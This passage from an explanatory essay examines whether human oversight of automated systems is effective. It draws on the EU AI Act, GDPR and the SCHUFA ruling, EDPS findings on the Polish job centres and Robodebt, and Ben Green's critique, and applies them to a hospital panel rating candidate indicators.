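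These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments in July 2026 moved the start of the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Article 14 would matter to the hospital if a warning system built from its indicators counted as high-risk, but it doesn't specifically cover panels that rate candidate indicators during development.

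An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Some exceptions to this right require the organisation to offer human intervention. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes, both laws rely on human oversight as a safeguard, so it matters what conditions the human must meet for the safeguard to work.

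The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with part of this question in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for someone, and a lender then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision, but the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An organisation therefore can't always avoid the rule on automated decisions by having a person give the final answer. The judgment concerns decisions about individuals, so it wouldn't cover the hospital panel's ratings, but a panel that approves nearly everything raises the same doubt about who is deciding.

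The EDPS paper offers no legal interpretation, but it reaches a similar practical conclusion. If people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions. The paper also explains how human oversight can be formally in place but ineffective. Advisers in Polish job centres could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff who were supposed to review automated debt notices often sent them without proper checks because management wanted a high volume.

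The EDPS wants regular outside audits of how much people rely on a system, whether they have enough time, and whether they judge before or after seeing its output. In the hospital, such an audit could include deliberately planted flaws to test whether reviewers catch them.

### Can oversight make a faulty system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. He thinks that requiring oversight can therefore do harm by giving false reassurance. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The public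 should then be able to review the case before the agency goes ahead.

In the hospital, a manager might dismiss doubts about the generator because nine clinicians approve every indicator. If the clinicians catch few of the flaws, their approval makes the list look safer than it is.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) takes the criticism seriously but finds the evidence mixed. In some tasks, for instance, people working with a machine were more accurate when they had to choose from a set of answers it proposed. The paper therefore sets out conditions for effective oversight, which the EDPS also adopts: overseers need the power to intervene, enough information to judge the system's output, freedom to act on their judgment, and intentions that fit the role. A rating-only panel has some power to intervene because it can reject candidates, but it often lacks the information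 to judge them.

The EDPS agrees with Green that oversight must not become an excuse for using a defective system. But it sees human oversight as one safeguard among several, alongside testing before release and improvements to the system. It also recommends that investigators look for faults in the whole arrangement before they blame the operator. This approach answers Green's concern only if the other safeguards exist. A hospital that skipped its tests because it had a panel would be using oversight as the excuse he warns about.

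The two sides disagree more about who should have to prove that oversight works than about whether it can. Under Green's proposal, the hospital would need evidence before it relied on its panel, and a seeded trial is one way to get some. But a good result could give false reassurance. If the clinicians caught 18 of 20 planted errors, but none of the 20 resembled the lactate indicator, the manager could cite a high catch rate while that indicator might still reach the wards.
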